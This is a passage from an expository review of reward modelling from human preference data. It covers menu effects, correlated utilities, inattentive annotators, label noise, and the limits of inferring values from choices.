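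In one of their examples, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a new response is added close to one of those weighted 0.375, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the new response gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. If the two food descriptions each had half the weight of the others, romance would stay ahead of art. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with this method, a sufficiently close copy can change the scores only slightly, as long as each person values similar responses similarly.

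They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies to the data, after which descriptions of art did. With the weights, the averages stayed about the same when the near-copies were added.

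This supports the proof but doesn't show that duplicates cause much trouble in real data, as the researchers acknowledge. They also note that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly by topic. The method also depends on a good measure of similarity. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may count as similar even though people would judge them very differently. And the method is designed for pairs, so it doesn't solve the problem with picking the best of four.

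### What pairs cannot reveal

Using only pairs avoids the worst errors, but it also hides which responses appeal to the same people. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove this limitation for the correlated probit, a random utility model in which each person's utilities for the responses come from a joint normal distribution. Two utilities can be correlated, meaning that the same people tend to like both responses, as with "cat" and "feline". For any such distribution over three or more responses, infinitely many others predict exactly the same choices between pairs.

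In the simplest case, every response has an average utility of zero, so each pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. The pairwise results are the same whether "cat" and "feline" appeal to exactly the same people or liking one is unrelated to liking the other.

Choices from a menu of three can distinguish these cases. If the three utilities are independent and have equal variance, each message gets a third of the choices. If "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of 0.8 and "dog" is independent of both, "dog" gets about 43%. If the correlation is perfect, "dog" gets half. A model that allows correlations can therefore use the same change in shares that causes errors in a logit model.

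Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices among three responses are enough to recover all the average utilities and correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale. Their proof uses the probability of each possible ranking of three responses. Developers can work out these probabilities by combining choices from pairs with choices from menus of three, so annotators don't have to provide full rankings. For example, suppose 60% of people choose B over C, and 35% choose B when A is also available. Then the remaining 25% who prefer B to C must like A best, so they rank the responses A, B, C.

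This subtraction assumes that adding A to the menu doesn't change anyone's utilities. If A is a decoy that makes B more popular, as in the attraction effect, B's share could rise from 60% to 65%, and the calculation would put the share of people with the ranking A, B, C at −5%. So larger menus can reveal differences in taste, but they can also let context effects distort the answer.

The method also needs a lot of data. The number of observations required for the guarantee grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and every pair of responses has to appear together many times. That is feasible for a list of ten dishes, but in most preference data each response appears only once or a few times, so a reward model would have to learn from the text which responses tend to appeal to the same people.

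Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well different models predict a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When they simulated options with equal average utility and strong correlations, the logit model got 50% right, no better than chance. The correlated model also got 50% right when they trained it on pairs, but 79% when they trained it on best-of-three choices.

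Real data gave much smaller improvements. The researchers used rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, but no AI responses.

| Data | Logit model | Correlated model trained on pairs | Correlated model trained on best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, with every person ranking every option | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

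The correlated model clearly did better with menus of three than with pairs, but it barely beat the logit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small margin to large differences in average popularity. If nearly everyone prefers one film to another, knowing who likes similar films helps little.

Correlations may matter more when a system can offer several options. The researchers used their models to find the two kinds of sushi that would best serve the whole group. Under the logit model, the best pair was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular but appeal to much the same people. Under the correlated model trained on best-of-three choices, it was tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides opinion, but many of the people who love it are less keen on tuna, so more people got their favourite. Similarly, a chatbot that offers two drafts of an email might do better to offer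 two different drafts than the two with the highest scores.

According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues also find that pairwise choices may not be enough to separate groups' preferences when developers using DPO don't know which group each annotator belongs to. They suggest asking annotators to choose among three responses.

### How many responses do annotators see?

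Pairs still seem to be the most common format. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes this to their simplicity and their easy fit with models like Bradley–Terry. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system in public use whose developers trained its reward models on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes pairs as typical for image generators too.

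Some preference data also comes from larger menus, usually of three or four responses. In PRISM, people see answers from four models at the start of a conversation and two answers at a time after that, but they score each answer instead of picking one. OpenAI has asked people to rank responses. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people rank four responses to each prompt, and 982 people rank three in a follow-up study. For part of their analysis, they split the follow-up rankings into pairs, which preserves what the majority prefers.

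Some datasets turn one preferred response and several rejected ones into pairs. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts, most of which have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the accepted response. Making pairs this way is safer than making them from someone's favourite among similar AI responses, because an expert usually wrote the accepted response to be better than all the others.

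Picking one favourite from several responses is the format most exposed to the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta that used this format to collect 233,319 choices from 3,603 people in five countries. Each person picked from four responses at a time, a number the researchers describe as the usual maximum.

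They also provide evidence that ordinary menus are lopsided. They had 21 language models write sets of four responses to everyday prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which values the responses expressed. On average, only 15% of the sets included any response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. If the four responses are independent, about 4% of responses lean towards traditional values, so ζ is about 0.96 for the secular kind. The threshold for menus of four is then about 73%. If people cared about nothing else, a reward model trained on their favourites would rank traditional responses first even if 70% of people preferred secular ones. People also care about other things, such as whether the answer is useful, so the real effect would be weaker.

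For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues made the menus more varied by asking one model to write several responses at once, each with different values. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. They wanted annotators to be able to express a wider range of preferences, but more balanced menus should also reduce the error from assuming IIA. Some error will remain because the first menu in each conversation had three varied responses and one ordinary response from Llama, and annotators who like the ordinary response will still be split between it and any response that resembles it.

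These examples don't show what the leading companies do when they train their latest models. AI judges can also pick from menus, and they may not satisfy IIA any better than people do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested a range of models on six assumptions about rational choice, including transitivity and IIA, and found that the models satisfied IIA least.

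## What does a reward model learn from hurried or inattentive comparisons?

Showing annotators two responses at a time avoids the worst errors of larger menus, but it doesn't make them read carefully. An annotator in a hurry will notice that one answer is rude but may miss that the other gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Xing works out what happens when developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to such choices. In Xing's model,

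log odds of A over B = default + sensitivity × (true value of A − true value of B).

The true value of a response is how good the annotator would judge it to be after considering everything relevant. The default is a bias towards one response for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen. Xing takes the form of the equation from the theory of rational inattention, and lets both the default and the sensitivity vary from pair to pair. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the default is always zero and the sensitivity is constant.

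### Close pairs and hidden differences

In this model, annotators can split almost evenly for two very different reasons:

| Pair | Difference in true value | Sensitivity | Log odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good pancake recipes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Two medical answers, one with a wrong dose | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52% |

The recipes are hard to compare because they are close in value, whereas the medical answers differ greatly in a way that is easy to miss. The reward model learns a difference of 0.1 in both cases, which is correct for the recipes but 20 times too small for the medical answers. A language model trained on these scores gets almost no extra reward for giving the right dose, and may give up accuracy for a slightly friendlier tone.

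Xing argues that the hidden differences matter most for safety, because a subtly misleading answer is hard to spot. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who skimmed or looked for keywords, trusted fluent, well-organised answers, and struggled to detect contradictions and subtle biases.

Sensitivity is hard to measure for AI responses because nobody knows their true values. Xing instead uses an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Sensitivity ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For the smallest difference in angle, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. There was also something like a default, in that looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step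 improvement in its angle. But people may look longer at a bar because they already favour it, and judging angles is very different from judging essays.

### When a slower reader would have chosen differently

If there is no default, equal sensitivity is harmless because it only rescales the scores. If everyone hurries and the sensitivity β halves, the loops still sum to zero and the ranking stays the same.

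This changes when there is a default. Suppose the better response is ahead by 1 in true value, but the worse one sounds more confident, which adds 0.3 to the log odds in its favour. When β is 1, the log odds of choosing the better response are 0.7, and 67% of annotators choose it. When β falls to 0.2, the log odds are −0.1, and only 48% do. Hurrying has weakened the effect of true value on their choices but left the effect of confidence unchanged. If the default gives each response a fixed boost, whatever it is compared with, the log odds around each loop of comparisons still sum to zero and nothing in the data looks wrong.

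Differences in sensitivity between people need not change the ranking of responses if developers assign pairs at random. Pooling careful and careless annotators can make cycle sums nonzero. But if there are no defaults and every pair gets the same mix of annotators, a larger difference in value still produces a larger majority, so the better response wins more comparisons overall and gets the higher score. The ranking can be wrong when sensitivity depends on the pair. Liu and colleagues note that a common refinement of the standard model gives each annotator one sensitivity for all contexts, so it can't represent a person who finds one difference obvious and another hard to see.

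### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Xing's main example shows that uneven sensitivity can reverse a ranking even when there are no defaults and the majority is right about every pair. Imagine three answers, A, B and C, to a question about a painkiller. B and C are almost identical, but C gives too high a dose, so the difference is easy to see. A is better than both, but its wording is so different that an annotator has to read all of it to see why. Let ε be a small positive number.

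| Comparison | Difference in true value | Sensitivity | Log odds | Majority when ε is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The log odds around the loop sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. They would have to sum to zero for three scores to fit them exactly, so the Bradley–Terry model can only approximate them.

To find the compromise, set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores a and b. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. The loss is then lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For small log odds, a probability is roughly one half plus a quarter of the log odds, so matching the wins amounts to matching each response's total log odds. For A, the predicted total is (a − b) + a and the actual total is ε + ε. For B, the predicted total is (b − a) + b and the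 actual total is −ε + 5ε. This gives two equations:

2a − b = 2ε

2b − a = 4ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. B gets the highest score, although A is the best answer and a majority prefers A to each of the others.

Counting wins shows why. If 100 people compare each pair and ε is 0.4, A wins 120 times, B wins 128 times and C wins 52 times. B beats C by enough to more than offset its loss to A. Solving the model exactly gives scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. It therefore predicts that 53% of people will choose B over A, but 60% actually choose A.

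Training can then magnify a small mistake. If the starting language model is equally likely to give A or B and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, the trained model gives B more than three times as often as A.

The result also depends on which pairs developers collect. With the same majorities, A would come first if annotators compared A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs. Xing shows more generally that, when the log odds are small, the fitted scores are those whose differences come closest to the log odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

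The example depends on very uneven sensitivity, though. For these true values and small log odds, B overtakes A only if the sensitivity for B and C is more than twice the sum of the other two. In the earlier example with majorities of 73%, 73% and 60%, the model still ranks the responses correctly. The cyclic share of the log odds is 31% in Xing's example and 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes, though it could be larger for three answers to one question than for whole models. Xing has proved that the reversal is possible, but nobody has yet found it in real preference data.

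### Why more labels don't help

With unlimited data, the model learns the scores 8ε/3 and 10ε/3, so extra labels bring it closer to those scores, not to the true values.

A cleverer model wouldn't necessarily do better, because choices alone don't separate value, sensitivity and default. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B, so the log odds are 0.4. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | True value of A minus B | Sensitivity | Default towards A |
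|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A is worse, but looks better | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A million more labels would confirm the 60% figure but wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations. Xing proves that for any set of comparisons and any proposed true values, some combination of sensitivities and defaults reproduces the choices exactly.

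If developers could rule out defaults, even a small majority in a pair would identify the better response. In the painkiller example, taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores would then put A first. Developers still couldn't tell how much better A was, and they would need enough labels on every pair to be sure of the majorities.

For hidden differences, that takes a lot of labels. Suppose two responses differ in value by δ, there is no default, and the developer even knows the sensitivity β. To identify the better response with an error rate of at most α, whichever it is, the developer needs at least

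4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. If δ is 1 and the acceptable error rate is 5%, that means at least 4 labels when β is 1, 324 when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01. These are minimums, and a simple majority vote would need about 1,100 labels when β is 0.1. When β is 0, no number is enough.

A small difference in value between two responses increases the number of labels needed to identify the better one, just as low sensitivity does. But if the responses are nearly equal, it doesn't matter much which one the reward model scores higher. The need for more labels is a serious problem only when the difference is large but hard for annotators to notice.

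This also makes an even split a poor guide to which pairs need more labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label gives the most information about the difference in scores when annotators split evenly, because the outcome is hardest to predict. But Xing shows that the information in each label is also proportional to β². Annotators who choose at random split evenly too, and their labels carry no information about which response is better.

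### Flipping labels at random

Xing's argument is theoretical, but Wu measured the effect of wrong labels experimentally. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. One reward model had 86 million parameters and the other had 2 billion, both small by current standards. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

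He measured how often each model scored the chosen response higher (accuracy) and how much higher on average (the margin). He estimated from a fitted curve that the margin halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, then dropped to chance at 50%.

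Wu concludes that developers who check only accuracy could miss serious corruption. But a smaller margin is mostly what a correct model should have after random flips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the relevant formula. If a fraction f of labels flip, a true probability p becomes

(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p).

This pulls every probability towards one half. With 20% of labels flipped, the effect is:

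| True difference in score | Share choosing the better response | Share after flips | Log odds after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |

The differences between the reward model's scores shrink by roughly half, but the responses stay in the same order. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so with enough data it shouldn't change. The small drops in accuracy that Wu found come from limited data.

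Flipping labels changed the smaller model in some ways that its accuracy didn't show. With 10% of labels flipped, it disagreed with the version trained on the original labels about 11% of the time, even though its accuracy was almost the same. With 30% flipped, it disagreed 20% of the time. Many of these disagreements may be over close pairs whose order would also change if Wu retrained the model with a different random seed. The correlation between scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. When half the labels were flipped, so that they carried no information, the model still tended to rank responses by length.

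Other experiments support the view that random errors mostly increase the amount of data needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used the Bradley–Terry model to simulate 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free ones. Performance followed much the same trend as without noise, although the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average score on a standard benchmark fell from 80% when a quarter of the labels were random to 72% when three-quarters were. The score fell from 93% to 87% on ordinary chat questions and from 68% to 55% on a harder set, so random labels may do the most harm to judgments that are already difficult.

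### Picking the best of many responses

A developer cares less about the reward model's accuracy than about the answers people see. One way to test the reward model's effect on those answers that takes little compute is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model picked one response from up to 64, and the model trained on the original labels scored the pick. When that model also did the picking, its score for the selected response rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% selection was no better than random.

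Every corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimisation. The scores couldn't have fallen, because the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the first one, even if the numbers are meaningless. The rise is still a good reason not to judge a reward model by its own scores. The gain of 0.335 is probably inflated too, since the same model picked and judged the responses.

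Wang and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 20 responses, then measured how often a separate judge, GPT-5, preferred that pick to the language model's ordinary response. The results below are for standard reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data or on summaries of Reddit posts.

| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, dialogue | 80% | 78% | 70% |
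| Llama, 3 billion parameters, summaries | 79% | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters, dialogue | 63% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters, summaries | 81% | 76% | 63% |

In three of the four pairings of model and task, flipping a fifth of the labels lowered performance by only two to five points. The exception was Qwen on dialogue, where the selected response lost more often than it won once 40% of labels were flipped. The damage depends a lot on the model and the data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that 10% more flipped labels can reduce the win rate by 30%, a far larger drop than in most of these results.

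### Are random flips like human mistakes?

The dataset already contained mistakes before Wu corrupted it, so his 16% and 33% come on top of an unknown error rate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were originally wrong, but if the disagreements were all random slips, two people who agree 63% of the time would each be wrong about 25% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 39%. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Some of the disagreement surely reflects taste rather than error, so none of these figures is a reliable error rate.

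The experimental results depend heavily on how many labels were wrong to begin with. If 25% were already wrong, flipping 16% of all labels at random would bring the total to about 33%, because some flips would correct earlier mistakes. Flipping 40% would bring it to 45%, close to the 50% expected from random labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues argue that a fixed error rate is unrealistic, because annotators are more likely to make mistakes when responses are long, difficult or similar in quality. Wu compared the effects of flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins and the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clear ones left most of it intact. The smaller model disagreed with the uncorrupted version 40% of the time after he flipped the close pairs, compared with 23% after he flipped the clear ones.

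This doesn't show that careless choices between similar responses are especially harmful. Wu reversed every label in the group of close pairs, but an annotator who can't tell two responses apart will still choose the better one about half the time. Reversing them all trains the model to consistently prefer the worse response, which is closer to the effect of a strong default in favour of that response than to the effect of inattention.

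Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test of inattention, in which closer pairs were more likely to have their labels flipped, but not all of them did. With an average of 20% of labels flipped, the Qwen model's win rate on dialogue was 57%, compared with 56% when every pair was equally likely to be flipped. With 40% flipped, the rates were 46% and 44%. So concentrating random mistakes on close pairs made little difference, and if anything did slightly less harm than spreading them evenly.

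But both researchers identified close pairs by a reward model's scores, which don't distinguish answers of similar quality from answers whose differences annotators missed. If annotators rarely notice wrong doses, the two medical answers will get similar scores and be counted as a close pair. Randomly flipping labels can't reproduce this problem either. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the majority preference for each pair stays the same, and more data eventually restores the right order. But uneven sensitivity and defaults can produce a wrong ranking that more data won't fix.

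For a better imitation, a researcher could plant obvious and subtle faults in responses, then ask real annotators to choose between the responses under different time limits. The researcher would know the right answer in every pair and could check whether the reward model had learned to penalise the subtle faults.

### When a few slips change a prediction

Small error rates can matter when nearly everyone agrees. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how a Bradley–Terry model's prediction for one pair changes when its probabilities for other pairs change slightly. The model's log odds for A over B are the sum of its log odds for A over C and for C over B. Near 0% or 100%, a tiny change in probability is a large change in log odds, so the prediction for A over B can change a lot.

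They demonstrated this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia. The prompt asked for a poison that would make someone ill without killing them. One response asked why the user wanted to know, and the researchers made a second version by adding a sentence expressing reluctance to answer. They compared both versions with a long harmful answer and a short, vaguer one.

| Response | Chance of beating the long harmful answer | Chance of beating the short harmful answer |
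|---|---|---|
| Asks why | 99.9% | 95% |
| Asks why and expresses reluctance | 98.2% | 44% |

A change of less than two percentage points in one column goes with a change of 51 points in the other, and the reward model ends up scoring a harmful answer above a reluctant one. The first change looks small only as a percentage, because the added sentence lowered the response's score by about 3.3, a large drop on the scale the model uses. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't explain why the sentence lowered the score so much.

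The example raises a greater concern about labels. Among 100 annotators, true rates of 99.9% and 98% differ by only about two votes but imply very different scores. Suppose annotators click on the wrong response 2% of the time. The first response's chance of beating the long harmful answer falls from 99.9% to 97.9%, and the long harmful answer's chance of beating the short one rises from 1.4% to 3.4%. A model fitted exactly to those two figures would predict that the first response beats the short harmful answer only 62% of the time, instead of 95%. An error rate far below the ones Wu tested would therefore hide most of the difference between the first response and the short harmful answer, unless annotators also compared those two directly.

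Some reward models often make near-certain predictions. On 21% of the 8,552 test comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, the Nvidia model gave the chosen response at least a 99% chance of winning. A smaller, older model did so on only 2%.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether the swings appear in language models trained with DPO. In one version, they made 99% of the training comparisons between "dog" and "cat" favour "dog", varied the share favouring "cat" over "bird" from 0% to 100%, and never compared "dog" with "bird". The trained model's preference between "dog" and "bird" jumped from one extreme to the other after fairly small changes in the data. The change was more gradual when the comparisons between "dog" and "cat" were evenly split. Some jumps happened where the formula doesn't predict them, so it explains only part of what the language model learned.

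## Can a learning algorithm correct for inconsistent choices?

If people choose badly in predictable ways, an algorithm that knows those ways could infer what they value from their choices. For example, a developer who knows how much annotators favour long answers could subtract the effect of length. But Xing showed that the same votes can fit many combinations of value, sensitivity and default. The problem extends beyond comparisons between responses, since no algorithm can learn from behaviour alone both what people want and how they err.

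### Separating wants from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies algorithms that watch what someone does and infer the reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that the person is trying to maximise. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The algorithm sees only the behaviour, so it can't rule out any pair of planner and reward function that would produce it.

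Some of these pairs are absurd. Suppose an annotator always picks the more accurate of two answers:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Picks what they want |
| Inaccurate answers | Picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing | Picks the accurate answer by reflex |
| To make exactly the choices they make | Picks what they want |

More data can't distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict the same choices in every situation. An AI system that acts on the wrong one could do great harm. Whatever the system does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the system at least half the largest possible loss.

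Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break such ties, doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The absurd explanations need little more than that program and an instruction such as "do this whatever the reward", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Adding two minus signs also turns "wants accuracy and chooses well" into "wants inaccuracy and chooses backwards", so comparing simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

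The proof applies to any programming language that can express these few operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias. For instance, it must explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the tie between a reward function and its opposite remains.

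### Modest assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations. It would help to know whether she was working out the odds or reading Bob's face, but the observer would need some way to tell what she was thinking.

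A fairly weak assumption about how people choose can let an algorithm infer a lot about their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. It assumes that the doctor would rather be right than wrong, which rules out the explanation that the doctor is aiming for the wrong decision. If tests settled every diagnosis, all such doctors would act alike, and nobody could tell which mistake a particular doctor considered worse. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the doctor treats patients whose chance of a heart attack is above some threshold. A doctor who treats at 20% but not at 10% must consider a missed heart attack between four and nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

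Laidlaw and Russell prove that an algorithm can recover this trade-off exactly even for some doctors who decide badly, such as one who ignores certain test results. However, the algorithm needs to know how likely each patient is to be having a heart attack. Most questions people ask chatbots have no record of comparable probabilities.

What an algorithm can learn also depends on how much it assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the algorithm assumes only that the person's choices get close to the best option on average over time, it can do well at finding the best option by guessing whatever the person chose last. But under that assumption, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is than the others. If the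 algorithm instead assumes that the person comes to follow the logit formula with a known sensitivity, it can recover the scores from how often the person chooses each option.

Annotators' errors can be useful. If annotators with the same tastes never made a mistake, the votes on every pair of responses would split 100% to 0%. The votes would show how the annotators ranked the responses, but not how much they preferred one to another.

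### Learning the bias, or assuming it

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have an algorithm learn the planner, a person's method of making decisions, from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make this possible. One is that people are close to rational, so the algorithm can start with a planner that makes only random errors and adjust it to fit the person's systematic ones. The other is that there are examples where what the person wants is already known, so the algorithm can learn the planner from those first. But Horter and colleagues note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that researchers who try to learn the planner often get better results when they build in known biases.

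The second assumption might work with annotators as follows. Suppose they compare pairs of maths answers that are equally correct and clear, and choose the longer one 82% of the time. Length then adds 1.5 to the log odds of choosing an answer. On a question with no checkable answer, they choose the longer response 62% of the time, which is log odds of 0.5. Subtracting 1.5 leaves −1, so the algorithm estimates that only 27% of annotators would choose that response if its length had no influence. This estimate is right only if length has the same effect on both kinds of question and never makes a response better. An extra paragraph may improve an answer about history, for example.

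Developers could also assume a particular bias from the start. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a biased person's choices can reveal more than a perfectly rational person's if the algorithm models the bias correctly. In one example, someone near a hole can go for either of two rewards, worth 1 and 4. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so this move provides no information about the rewards. An optimist heads straight for the larger reward despite the risk. An algorithm that correctly models the person as an optimist can therefore infer which reward is larger, while one that models them as rational might infer that they don't mind falling in.

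Annotators' inconsistent choices are hard to correct for because their biases are hard to know. Neither decoy effects nor cycles always run in the same direction, and a correction of the right size but in the wrong direction would double the error.

### What are people judging?

Some choices look like mistakes only because researchers have misunderstood what people are judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies people who compare short clips of an agent, such as a car or a robot, doing a task. The standard model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the larger total. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. The agent loses 2 points in both, so the standard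 model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

Knox and colleagues suggest that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no part, they define this shortfall, the regret, as

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end).

If the goal is five steps away, the best total reward from the start is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a reward of −2, and the best total from there is −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps away from it also give −2, but the best total from there is −7, so the regret is 4. In the regret model, the log odds of choosing one clip over another are the second clip's regret minus the first's. The log odds of choosing the clip of the agent walking towards the goal are therefore 4, which means 98% of people should choose it.

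Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind are enough to recover a reward function that favours the same best behaviour as the true one. The standard model doesn't guarantee this, for instance when people's choices contain no noise. In an experiment in a simple simulated world, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the standard model did, and agents trained with it behaved more as people wanted.

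The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely when they aren't experts. It also assumes that they judge a decision rather than how it happened to turn out, so they wouldn't approve of buying a lottery ticket just because it won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

For most chatbot data, the regret model makes no difference. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions. The models could disagree about unfinished work, such as two AI agents' first ten steps in fixing a bug. An agent that spent those steps finding the cause may have less to show than one that hid the symptoms, but it is closer to a proper fix.

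### Trusting some choices less

Horter and colleagues keep the standard model but give each choice its own sensitivity, β. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05.

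Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting scores put the biased answer 1.1 points ahead. If the judge gives the three biased choices a D of 0.8 and the correct one a D of 0.2, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer 2.5 points ahead. The algorithm treats the three choices with high D as nearly random, so they have little effect on the scores.

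The judge assesses the choice rather than the question, so annotators who avoid a trap keep their influence. One well-known trap describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The judge should give a high β to someone who picks the first.

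Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to reveal 29 biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one, then labelled the biased answer as the preferred one in a set proportion of the training examples. The untrained language model chose the correct answer 42% of the time. After training, it did so at these rates:

| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
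|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers constructed the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles real people's choices. When three-quarters of the labels are wrong by design, most of the useful information must come from the judge. The main comparisons are with fixed or random values of β, not with a model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, so it isn't clear that the simulated human choices added anything.

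The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts were backwards, and chose k and θ using questions with known answers. The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed β, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge identified at least 85% of the time. For the four biases where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one percentage point.

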